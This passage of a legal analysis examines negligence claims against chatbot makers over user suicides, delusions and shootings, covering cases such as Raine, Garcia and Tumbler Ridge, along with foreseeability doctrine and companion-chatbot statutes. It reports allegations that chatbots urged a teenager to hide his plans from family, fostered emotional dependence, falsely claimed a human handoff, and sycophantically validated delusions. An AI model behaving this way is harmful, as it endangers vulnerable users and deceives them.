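The closest California precedent favoring defendants is *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1988. Kenneth Nally killed himself in 1979 after an earlier attempt. His parents alleged that four of the church's pastoral counselors had negligently failed to refer him to licensed psychotherapists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Reject 'Clergy Malpractice' Claim in Suicide*. The court held 5–2 that pastoral and other nonprofessional counselors have no duty to refer a suicidal person to a psychiatrist or otherwise prevent the suicide. Chief Justice Lucas called such duties for pastoral counselors "impractical, and quite possibly unconstitutional", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Suit Blaming Suicide on Clergy Malpractice Killed*.

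OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is at most a nonprofessional counselor, with no license and no custody of anyone. The *Nally* majority also held that knowing of a danger is not enough to create a special relationship. That holding is an obstacle for families, whereas in Florida Judge Conway found foreseeable risk plus control enough for a duty of care.

The families can distinguish *Nally* in several ways. The central complaint in that case was that the counselors had failed to refer a young man to someone else. The Raines allege that ChatGPT urged Adam to keep his plans from his family, and a counselor who did that would have a much weaker defense than those in *Nally*. The majority also stressed that the church's counseling was voluntary and noncommercial. It did not want to discourage people from helping others for free, a concern that hardly applies to a company that charges a monthly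 subscription.

The remaining distinction depends on how the product is presented. In a separate opinion in *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, Justice Kaufman read the majority as suggesting that a counselor who claims to be competent to treat suicidal people does owe them a duty. On that reading, Character.AI would have been exposed to liability. Garcia's complaint identified Characters labeled "Psychologist" and "Therapist", alleged that such Characters were among those the app recommended most often, and alleged that Sewell had talked to one presented as a licensed therapist. Yet Kaufman was "baffled" by the majority's holding, because he thought the evidence showed that the church's counselors had claimed this competence. He agreed that the parents should lose, but not because there was no duty. If he was right about the evidence, the exception is narrower than it looks, since the majority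 found no duty even though the counselors had claimed to be competent.

ChatGPT fits the exception less well. *ChatGPT will see you now* (2025), an article in the plaintiffs' lawyers' magazine *Advocate*, calls it an unlicensed digital therapist but acknowledges that OpenAI markets it as a general conversational tool. The exception also gives plaintiffs little help against a product that presents itself as a friend, since friends have no general duty to prevent a suicide. For such products, plaintiffs would do better to rely on what the chatbot wrote and how the company designed it.

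### Therapist, fiduciary or ordinary company

Some commentators would hold chatbot makers to a therapist's duties. *Lyons*, the federal suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, accuses OpenAI of practicing psychology without a license, according to the Daily Journal. A forensic psychiatry article, *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, argues that licensed professionals who gave the harmful advice researchers have obtained from popular models would probably be violating their duty to the patient. This comparison shows what a therapist's duty would require, but not why a company that never claimed to be a therapist should owe one.

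Another proposal would treat technology companies as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must put another person's interests ahead of their own. The law professor Jack Balkin developed the idea for companies that hold people's personal data, and it seems well suited to chatbots that people confide in. The duty would cover designs that keep a lonely user talking for the company's benefit, even if no single reply was dangerous. The law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company cannot be loyal to its users while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders who profit from those users' attention. Lior (2026) notes in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that the idea has not been widely adopted.

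Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues for a narrower duty, under which a company would have to act when its own systems flag a user as dangerous to himself or others, for example by restricting the account or alerting the authorities or an emergency contact. Lior's example is *Gavalas v. Google*, a wrongful death suit filed in March 2026. According to the complaint, Jonathan Gavalas had what he took to be a romantic relationship with Gemini, and Google flagged his account 38 times in five weeks but never restricted or suspended it.

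This approach spares courts from deciding whether a chatbot is a product, but Lior also identifies difficulties. Even trained therapists predict violence badly, and with so many users there would be many false alarms. A broad duty might push companies to monitor everyone's private conversations, or to stop monitoring so that they never learn anything that would oblige them to act. Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance. That seems plausible for a company that has already built monitoring tools, but less certain for a small developer that never had any.

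Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that harmful replies are foreseeable as a class even if no developer can predict a particular one. In Yao's view, this foreseeability helps to show that some duty exists but does not settle how to divide fault between the developer and everyone else involved. Yao therefore proposes a more detailed standard for the developer's duty, the "Reasonable Agent" standard, which includes checking the system against its limits while it runs and keeping logs for later investigation.

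The law professor Eric Goldman opposes the direction *Garcia* took. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, he called the ruling extremely dangerous for the whole AI industry and predicted that it would bring more suits. More suits did follow. He also raised the possibility that they would extinguish the industry, which has not happened, though Character Technologies is now bankrupt. On duty, he only quoted the judge's finding, and he expected the parties to fight over it again at summary judgment, but they settled first.

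### People harmed by a user

Some plaintiffs never used the chatbot but were hurt by someone who did. They usually argue that the company should have warned them or the police.

Arguments that the maker owes a duty of care rely mainly on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians notified the campus police, who released him after he promised to stay away from her, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that because of their special relationship with the patient, therapists who determine, or should determine, that the patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. According to Lior, 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect, and another 17 permit them to.

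OpenAI denies that it has a comparable duty in the suits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she described scenarios of gun violence, and its staff debated whether to tell the police. The province, one of the plaintiffs, alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to do so (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). By December 7, 2026, OpenAI had asked a federal court in California to dismiss the suits, arguing that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). It also said that ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

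The plaintiffs' strongest fact is that people at OpenAI looked at the conversations, as Poddar's therapist had listened to him. Their difficulty is that Tarasoff herself was a specific, known target. If Van Rootselaar named nobody, a court following *Tarasoff* closely would probably find no duty to the victims. The court may never reach this issue, because OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia. A British Columbia court would not have to follow *Tarasoff*. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports OpenAI's reasons for wanting the cases moved.

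OpenAI takes a similar position on the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges in a Florida federal court that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a survivor filed a separate federal suit in August 2026. A *Tarasoff* claim looks weak in Florida, where an appeal court declined to follow *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991). *McCain* may serve these plaintiffs better if they can show that ChatGPT's answers made the attack more dangerous, because its zone-of-risk test does not require the victim to be identified beforehand.

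The killing of Suzanne Adams in Connecticut is closer to *Tarasoff*, because her son's delusions allegedly concerned her. Her executor, First County Bank, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2025. The bank alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of the son's delusional thinking, according to Courthouse News. It does not have to rely on a duty to warn, because it also claims that ChatGPT was defective, and California has long allowed bystanders to sue over defective products.

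In *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the alleged victim had contacted the company herself. The law firm Edelson filed her complaint in San Francisco Superior Court in April. Doe says GPT-4o fed her former boyfriend's delusions and wrote dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. In August 2025, OpenAI closed his account for activity it classed as "Mass Casualty Weapons", rejected his appeal, and then restored the account the next day. In November, Doe reported him to OpenAI as her stalker. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she never heard from it again. His messages became death threats, and in January 2026 police arrested him over bomb threats and an assault with a deadly weapon. Doe has no access to his chat logs, so her account relies on what he sent her and on emails he copied to her.

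Doe's first claim is negligent entrustment, the rule that makes a person liable for lending a car to someone he knows is drunk. Lending the car is itself a careless act, so the injured person does not need a special relationship with the lender. Doe argues that restoring the account was the same kind of act. The analogy is new because the usual cases concern physical things such as cars and guns. A chatbot fits the rule better than a car in one respect, since the company can take it back at any moment. After Doe sued, OpenAI said it had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

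## When is harm to a vulnerable user foreseeable?

Negligence law does not require a chatbot company to predict the death of a particular user. How much the company must have been able to anticipate depends on which part of the claim is in dispute. The California Supreme Court distinguished these uses of foreseeability in *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), and a company can win on foreseeability in one part of the claim but lose on it in another.

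### Duty, breach and proximate cause

To decide whether a duty of care exists, a judge asks whether a general kind of conduct could foreseeably cause a general kind of harm. What Owen, the invented sixteen-year-old, wrote to Tern does not matter at this stage. Judge Conway's negligence ruling in *Garcia* addressed foreseeability only in this broad sense.

When jurors decide whether the company breached its duty, they consider how likely and how grave the harm was. A harm can be foreseeable and still too unlikely to require a precaution. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a ball hit out of a cricket ground struck a woman in the road. Batsmen had hit balls that far only about six times in some thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. Chatbot companies can expect less leniency, because the harm is often death and because they have so many users.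 If something happened to one in a million ChatGPT users each week, it would happen to hundreds of people a week. But the burden of a precaution also grows with the number of users it affects.

For proximate cause, the jury considers whether the type of harm was among the risks that made the conduct careless. Under *McCain*, the Florida cable case, the defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the injury would happen or how bad it would be, but it is not liable for an injury caused by a freakish chain of events. Tern's crisis message was meant to prevent injuries like Owen's. If his father had read the chats, driven off in a rage and hit a cyclist, the cyclist's claim against the company would probably fail. Judge Seeborg drew a similar line in *Lyons* between self-harm and violence to others.

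### Knowing that some users are in danger, and knowing which

A ladder manufacturer knows that some buyers will climb its ladders drunk, but not which ones. Under *McCain*, this general knowledge can be enough to create a duty. Specific knowledge means knowing that one identifiable person is in danger now. It supports a more serious accusation, that the company knew of the danger and carried on.

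People who sue manufacturers seldom have evidence that the company knew a particular user was in danger, because most manufacturers lose track of a product once they sell it. A chatbot company runs the product on its own servers and typically stores the conversations. A user may write that he is in danger, the product may save this information for later chats, and software may score it for risk. After a death, the family can often read the part of this record that the user could see on his phone or computer.

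In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the Raines rely heavily on records of Adam's ChatGPT use. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025. They also allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was sixteen and that he called it his "primary lifeline", and that by March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it, often past 2 a.m. According to the complaint, he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

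If these numbers are right, jurors would still have to decide what OpenAI knew. A score in a database is not the same as an employee reading the message, which allegedly happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. But negligence also covers what a company should have known, so the Raines can argue that a company that builds a detector ought to act on what it detects. Their allegation that OpenAI could analyze whole conversations for signs of crisis is weaker. They write that this analysis "would have revealed" the warning signs, which suggests that OpenAI did not run it on Adam's chats. The allegation therefore supports a claim that OpenAI should have known about the warning signs, but not that it did know.

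The last photograph Adam uploaded on the night he died allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk. OpenAI could argue that its software detected no danger that night. The Raines would answer that, after months of flags, the company should not have judged the image in isolation.

Specific knowledge is harder to prove when a user speaks in character. Sewell Setzer wrote to his favorite Character under an invented name, and his last question, about coming home, might not have alarmed a stranger who saw nothing else. But in an earlier message, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, he called the world cruel and himself meaningless, and promised the Character that he would "keep living". Software that checks one message at a time would probably miss the connection between these messages.

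### What the companies knew, and when

Plaintiffs can also use a company's internal warnings to show that it had general knowledge of the risk. The date of each warning matters, because jurors should judge a company by what it knew, or should have known, when it acted.

The earliest warning in these cases is from Google, where, according to Garcia's complaint, employees worried that users of the LaMDA model would "ascribe too much meaning" to its text, because people tend to assume that there is somebody behind fluent language. The quotation comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper written in part by people who had worked at Google. Judge Conway cited these paragraphs of the complaint among the allegations that the defendants knew the risks of Character.AI.

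The warning does not mention suicide and concerns a different company's model. That may not matter much for duty, because the founders of Character Technologies were working on LaMDA at Google, and a user who believes a Character means what it says is more likely to act on its words. To find breach, a jury would probably want a warning closer to the actual harm. Since the paper is public, plaintiffs could also cite it against companies with no link to Google, but only to show what a careful developer would have read.

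OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) explains what went wrong with a GPT-4o update that the company released on April 24 and 25 and began withdrawing on April 28. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause this, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreeable replies. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made the effect worse.

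The account is useful to plaintiffs mainly for what it reveals about OpenAI's procedures. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but none of the tests required before release measured it. Some expert testers said the updated model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The company later described this decision as "the wrong call". A jury could conclude that OpenAI put its users' approval ahead of its testers' judgment, but it could also credit the company with noticing the problem within three days, reversing the update and publishing the reasons.

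Adam Raine died on April 11, before this update, so it cannot have harmed him. His parents can still use the account of it to show that OpenAI was already discussing sycophancy in the model he used. The account is more relevant to later cases, such as that of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who died in August 2025, three months after OpenAI publicly acknowledged that agreeable replies could raise mental health concerns.

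### How many users are at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

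*ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied these small percentages to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives about 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. The same calculation gives 1.2 million for emotional attachment. The groups overlap, so the numbers cannot be added. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates might change significantly.

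The estimates do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Many of these people would have been in crisis anyway, and whether chatbots cause harm is a separate question. Harm is foreseeable if a company should expect some of its users to be in crisis, since a careless reply can hurt them whatever caused the crisis. It would be very difficult for OpenAI to deny that it should have expected such users after October 2025, about six months before Mathias Habib died.

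For earlier deaths, the estimates are weaker evidence. The family of someone who died in the summer of 2025 would have to show that OpenAI had similar data by then, or would have had it if it had looked, a question discovery could settle.

The newest survey evidence about teenagers comes from Gallup, which surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led to the use or the reverse.

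NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers a survey of 5,500 American students by the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention nonprofit. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for companionship or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Students who used AI when in distress were more likely to report past suicidal thoughts and attempts. This finding is the most relevant to foreseeability because it suggests that a disproportionate number of the students who confide in chatbots are at risk. The sample is not national, however. According to the Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the students came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with the foundation. Those schools and districts may have joined because they were worried about mental health.

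Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) draws on a nationally representative survey in which more than a third of American 9-year-olds had used a chatbot, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), another survey of Americans aged 9 to 17, 37% of those who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. The share was 45% among users who were sometimes or often lonely and 31% among the rest.

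Older surveys give very different figures for how many American teenagers use chatbots for companionship or emotional support. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of those surveyed in fall 2025 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. A few months earlier, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* had put the share who had ever used a companion at 72%. Much of the gap probably comes from the definition of a companion, since the higher figure covers general tools such as ChatGPT as well as apps like Character.AI, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Even Pew's figure means more than two million American teenagers, so a company that offers them a general assistant cannot plausibly claim that it did not expect emotional use.

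A national survey of people aged 13 to 24 by the Jed Foundation and the research company Surgo Health found that 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. Of these, 65% said they had done so because they had nobody they trusted to confide in. A company that assumes a parent or friend will notice a crisis is therefore likely to be wrong about the users who need help most.

### Children and fragile users

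The standard of care rises when the people at risk are children. California's model jury instruction No. 412 says that adults must anticipate the ordinary behavior of children and be more careful with them than with other adults. This matters for a company that knows children are among its users, even if it does not know a particular user's age. According to Garcia's complaint, the app stores rated Character.AI as suitable for children of twelve and older until August 2024. That rating makes it hard for the company to argue that it did not expect a fourteen-year-old to use it.

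Adults with a known vulnerability are also owed more care. The English case *Haley v. London Electricity Board* (1964) is a good analogy for chatbots. Workmen dug a trench in a London pavement and put up a barrier that was adequate for people who could see. A blind man walking alone with a white stick tripped over it and lost his hearing. The House of Lords held that the board should have anticipated blind pedestrians, who made up roughly one in 500 of the population. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% is about one user in 670 every week. *Haley* is therefore a good answer to the argument that a group is too small to consider. However, an American court need not follow it, and a chatbot safeguard may be much more intrusive than a proper fence around a trench, which costs little and inconveniences nobody.

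The chatbot company might argue that Owen was unusually fragile, and that any other sixteen-year-old would have closed the app. But under the "eggshell plaintiff" rule, named after an imaginary victim with a skull as thin as an eggshell, a defendant who wrongfully injures a fragile person must pay for the whole injury, even if a healthy person would have been hurt only slightly. California jurors hear the rule in instruction No. 3928.

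The rule determines how much a careless defendant pays, so Owen's mother must first prove that Tern's makers failed to take reasonable care toward users they should have had in mind. If she does, the company owes damages for all nine days Owen spent in the hospital, even if a boy without depression would have had only one bad evening.

Plaintiffs whose injury is purely emotional may find it harder to recover damages. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed recovery for serious emotional distress without physical injury, but measured seriousness by whether a reasonable, normally constituted person could cope with the situation. A company could cite that test against a user who alleges distress but no psychiatric illness or physical harm.

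In most current cases, the eggshell rule matters less than evidence that the companies expected fragile users. A long history of illness also doesn't make the harm less foreseeable if the user disclosed it. The Californian with bipolar disorder who sued in July 2026 says he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, according to Law360. Adam Raine told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about eleven. OpenAI can use that history to dispute causation by arguing that he would have died anyway, but he had also told ChatGPT how vulnerable he was.

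Families of users with no history of mental illness, such as Mathias Habib's, can prove causation more easily, but they cannot argue that the company should have recognized a pre-existing illness. They have to show either that the chats revealed the crisis as it developed or that the product was dangerous to an ordinary teenager.

### Misuse and hindsight

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI blamed Adam's death at least partly on his own misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also cited its terms of use, which bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent.

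Arguing that the use was unforeseeable is unlikely to succeed by itself. California's law on design defects extends to foreseeable misuse, and the surveys suggest that teenagers often bring their troubles to chatbots. OpenAI itself wrote in May 2025 that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", something it had not seen as much a year earlier. That remark may help OpenAI defend its decisions at the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, but it is less useful for the months in which Adam was writing to ChatGPT about suicide. The 100 referrals are evidence that OpenAI took precautions, but also that the software repeatedly identified a person who needed help.

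Hindsight can make a death seem more foreseeable than it was. Dark messages in a chat log look like warnings to jurors who know that the user died. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this effect in 1995 with mock decision-makers who considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Among those who judged before any flood, 24% thought the precaution necessary. Among those told that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent for not taking it, although both groups had the same information about the risk.

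Suicidal users are also hard for chatbot companies to identify because they are rare. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose software catches 99% of users in danger and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 1.2 million of 800 million weekly users are in danger, the software would flag nearly 1.2 million people correctly and about 8 million wrongly, so only about one flag in eight would be right.

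The false-alarm calculation is a good argument against calling the police after every flag, but a weaker one against a gentler response, such as changing how the chatbot replies, because a mistake then does the user little harm. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was already rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models, which does not require an employee to read them. The calculation also concerns a single flag. A user flagged 377 times over several months, as the Raines allege, is far less likely to be a false alarm.

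In the suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI can more easily argue that it could not have known of the danger, because someone planning a crime has a reason to hide it. Many users in the companion chatbot cases allegedly openly described the danger they were in.

The argument that the harm seems foreseeable only in hindsight may be most persuasive in the cases about delusions, a less familiar risk than suicide. OpenAI did not say until October 2025, a month before Madden, Brooks and Irwin sued, that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI could argue that it began testing for the problem once it understood it. The plaintiffs could reply that it would have understood the problem sooner if it had tested, and in discovery they would look for complaints about delusions that users sent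 to OpenAI before October 2025.

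## Where would a court find the standard of reasonable care?

The judge in Owen's case would tell the jurors to consider what a reasonably careful company would have done. That instruction doesn't list any safeguards, so each side has to present evidence of what careful chatbot companies do. Evidence that the company broke a safety statute can come close to settling whether it breached its duty, but most other evidence only helps the jury decide.

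### What other companies do

Jurors may consider the customs of an industry, but custom does not bind them. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeal decision about two tugs that lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. With working radios, the captains would have heard a storm warning and taken shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand found the tugs at fault anyway, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". California's model jury instruction No. 413 also treats custom as only one factor.

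In practice, custom hurts a careless company more than it helps a typical one. If Tern's competitors all had crisis messages that worked in long chats, Owen's mother could show that the precaution was possible and affordable. If none of them did, the company could say it was no worse than the rest, and she would cite *The T.J. Hooper*. According to McGuireWoods, Zane Shamblin's parents make the first kind of argument, alleging that effective guardrails were already in use elsewhere when their son died. But the industry is young and its products change every few months, so a jury may find no settled custom.

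### Statutes and negligence per se

Sometimes a legislature has already decided what care requires. Section 669 of California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was negligent if:

- the defendant violated a statute;
- the violation caused the injury;
- the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury;
- the victim belonged to the group the statute was meant to protect.

Normally, the jury decides the first two points and the judge decides the others. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. The presumption replaces only proof of breach, so the plaintiff must still establish a duty of care and an injury.

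In Florida, under *deJesus v. Seaboard Coast Line Railroad* (1973), breaking a law that protects a particular class of people from a particular type of injury is negligence per se, while breaking most other safety laws is only evidence of negligence.

The statute Megan Garcia relied on, section 847.0135(5)(a) of the Florida Statutes, applies only to someone who intentionally simulates a sexual act live and knows, or should know, that a viewer is under sixteen. Sewell was fourteen, so he belonged to the protected group, but it is less clear whether anyone broke the law. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida quoted a message in which a Character kissed him "passionately" and moaned, but a jury might not consider written role-play a live simulation, or think that the company intended it. The kind of injury would probably have been the hardest point, because the statute protects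 children from sexual exploitation and Garcia was suing mainly over a suicide. She might have had to show that the sexual messages, and not just the app as a whole, contributed to his death.

The four ChatGPT death cases from November 2025 have the opposite problem. They rely on a statute that the Volokh Conspiracy identifies as section 401(a) of California's Penal Code. The deaths are easily the kind of injury the statute covers, and the people who died easily fall within the group it protects, but the aid or encouragement of suicide must be deliberate. In *McCollum*, the case about Ozzy Osbourne's records, the appeal court read section 401 as requiring active and intentional participation in the events leading to the suicide.

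The law does not treat a chatbot as a person with intentions, so the families have to show that people at OpenAI had the intent. The Shamblins allege that OpenAI deliberately aided their son's suicide by designing ChatGPT to stay engaged with suicidal users, romanticize suicidal thinking and display a message about a handoff to a human when no handoff took place. OpenAI can reply that it chose a warm and persistent style without intending anyone's death. That reply looks strong unless discovery shows that managers knew ChatGPT was encouraging suicides and decided not to change it.

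Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists a California law, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The law should prevent OpenAI from denying responsibility for ChatGPT's messages on that ground, but it does not make a careless design decision deliberate.

The Shamblins also cite the involuntary manslaughter statute, section 192(b), which requires criminal negligence but not intent. Criminal negligence is worse than ordinary carelessness, so a family that could prove it would already have proved breach. The statute therefore adds little to the negligence claim, although the same evidence might support punitive damages.

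### California's SB 243

Plaintiffs can more easily rely on a law about chatbots. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any AI system that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Bots used only for customer service or productivity are exempt, as are some video game characters and voice assistants. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a product can do, not how the company sells it.

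The main provisions are:

- **Section 22602(a).** The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human.
- **Section 22602(b).** The chatbot may not engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details.
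- **Section 22602(c).** If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.
- **Section 22603.** From July 1, 2027, the operator must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it issued, and describe its protocols.
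- **Section 22604.** The operator must disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.
- **Section 22605.** Anyone injured by a violation may sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Suppose Owen injured himself in February 2026, a few weeks after SB 243 took effect. His mother could sue under section 22605 and also use the violation to presume negligence. Tern's company would say that it obeyed the law because it had a protocol, and that the law does not require a protocol to work every time. She would answer that the protocol has to include a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and that the company knew from its testers that the referral often did not appear in long chats. Her reading fits the purpose of the law better. The company's best defense may be to rebut the presumption by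 showing that it was already working hard on a repair.

Adam Raine and the four users whose deaths led to the November 2025 suits died before SB 243 took effect. Mathias Habib died in April 2026, when the law was in force, but he lived in Lebanon. SB 243 defines an operator as someone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. OpenAI clearly does so, but a court could conclude that the legislature meant to protect only users in the state.

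### Adam's Law

California's second companion-chatbot law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, protects users under eighteen. Governor Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, with most duties starting on July 1. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires operators to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. This will make it harder for a company to claim that it did not know a user was sixteen.

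Operators that admit children must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. Unless a linked parent changes the settings, memory of past conversations and push notifications must be off, and a child may use the chatbot for only one hour at a time and two hours a day. If the operator determines that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must notify a linked parent or give the child an easy way to reach a crisis line directly.

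Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

- discouraging a child from telling an appropriate adult about a safety concern;
- expressing romantic interest in the child;
- encouraging reliance on it for emotional support;
- using excessive flattery.

Several of these rules resemble the allegations in *Raine* and *Garcia*.

A harmed child, or a parent acting for the child, may sue for actual damages over a breach of the crisis protocol, the default settings or certain other safeguards. If the harm is emotional, it must amount to serious distress. A breach of the risk-assessment duty does not let the family sue, though public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child. If an operator knows that a child died or seriously harmed themselves because of the chats, Adam's Law also requires it to keep the relevant conversations for at least three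 years, which will help families who sue.

According to the version history on CalMatters (2026), earlier drafts of the law would have imposed a general duty to ensure that a companion chatbot does not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and would have allowed punitive damages in suits by children. The final law contains neither provision. A company may argue from this that the legislature rejected a broad duty of care, but the enacted text expressly preserves duties under other law, including negligence.

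Adam's Law may also leave a six-month gap in California's chatbot rules for minors. It deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, and nothing in the text delays the deletion past January 1, 2027, but most of the replacements do not start until July. Until then, California would apparently have an age-check requirement but hardly any chatbot rules specific to minors. The crisis protocol for all users would remain.

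### New York and the other states

New York's law took effect first, on November 5, 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), an operator may not provide an AI companion without a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. This wording helps plaintiffs more than SB 243's in one respect, because it expressly requires detection. Operators must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and at least every three hours in a long one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

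Only the attorney general can enforce the New York law (Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*). Penalties run up to $15,000 a day (Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*) and go to a suicide prevention fund. An injured New Yorker could still cite a violation in an ordinary negligence suit, but the company would argue that the legislature chose to leave enforcement to the attorney general.

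MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026 but lists only eleven, including California and New York. All of the laws require a protocol for responding to suicidal users. Requirements to remind users that they are talking to AI vary more, and only some states require hourly reminders for minors. Because the states agree on crisis referrals, a company that didn't provide them would find it hard to persuade a jury that it had used reasonable care.

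The table lists the laws whose starting dates and remedies are clearest. Nebraska and Rhode Island also passed laws in 2026. Orrick lists no companion-chatbot law in Florida, so plaintiffs there still depend on general tort law and older statutes. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) is the source for the right to sue in Oregon, and the details for Washington are from Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* and IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate*.

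| Law | In force | Can an injured person sue? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 5, 2025 | No, only the attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Yes, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| Iowa, SF 2417 | July 1, 2026 | Unclear; actual damages or up to $1,000 per violation |
| Hawaii, SB 3001 | July 14, 2026 | Unclear; a breach is an unfair trade practice |
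| California, Adam's Law | January 1, 2027; most duties July 1, 2027 | Yes, a child or a parent acting for the child |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | Yes, under the state's consumer protection act |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | Yes, for statutory damages |
| Colorado, HB 1263 | January 1, 2027 | Unclear; a breach is an unfair trade practice |
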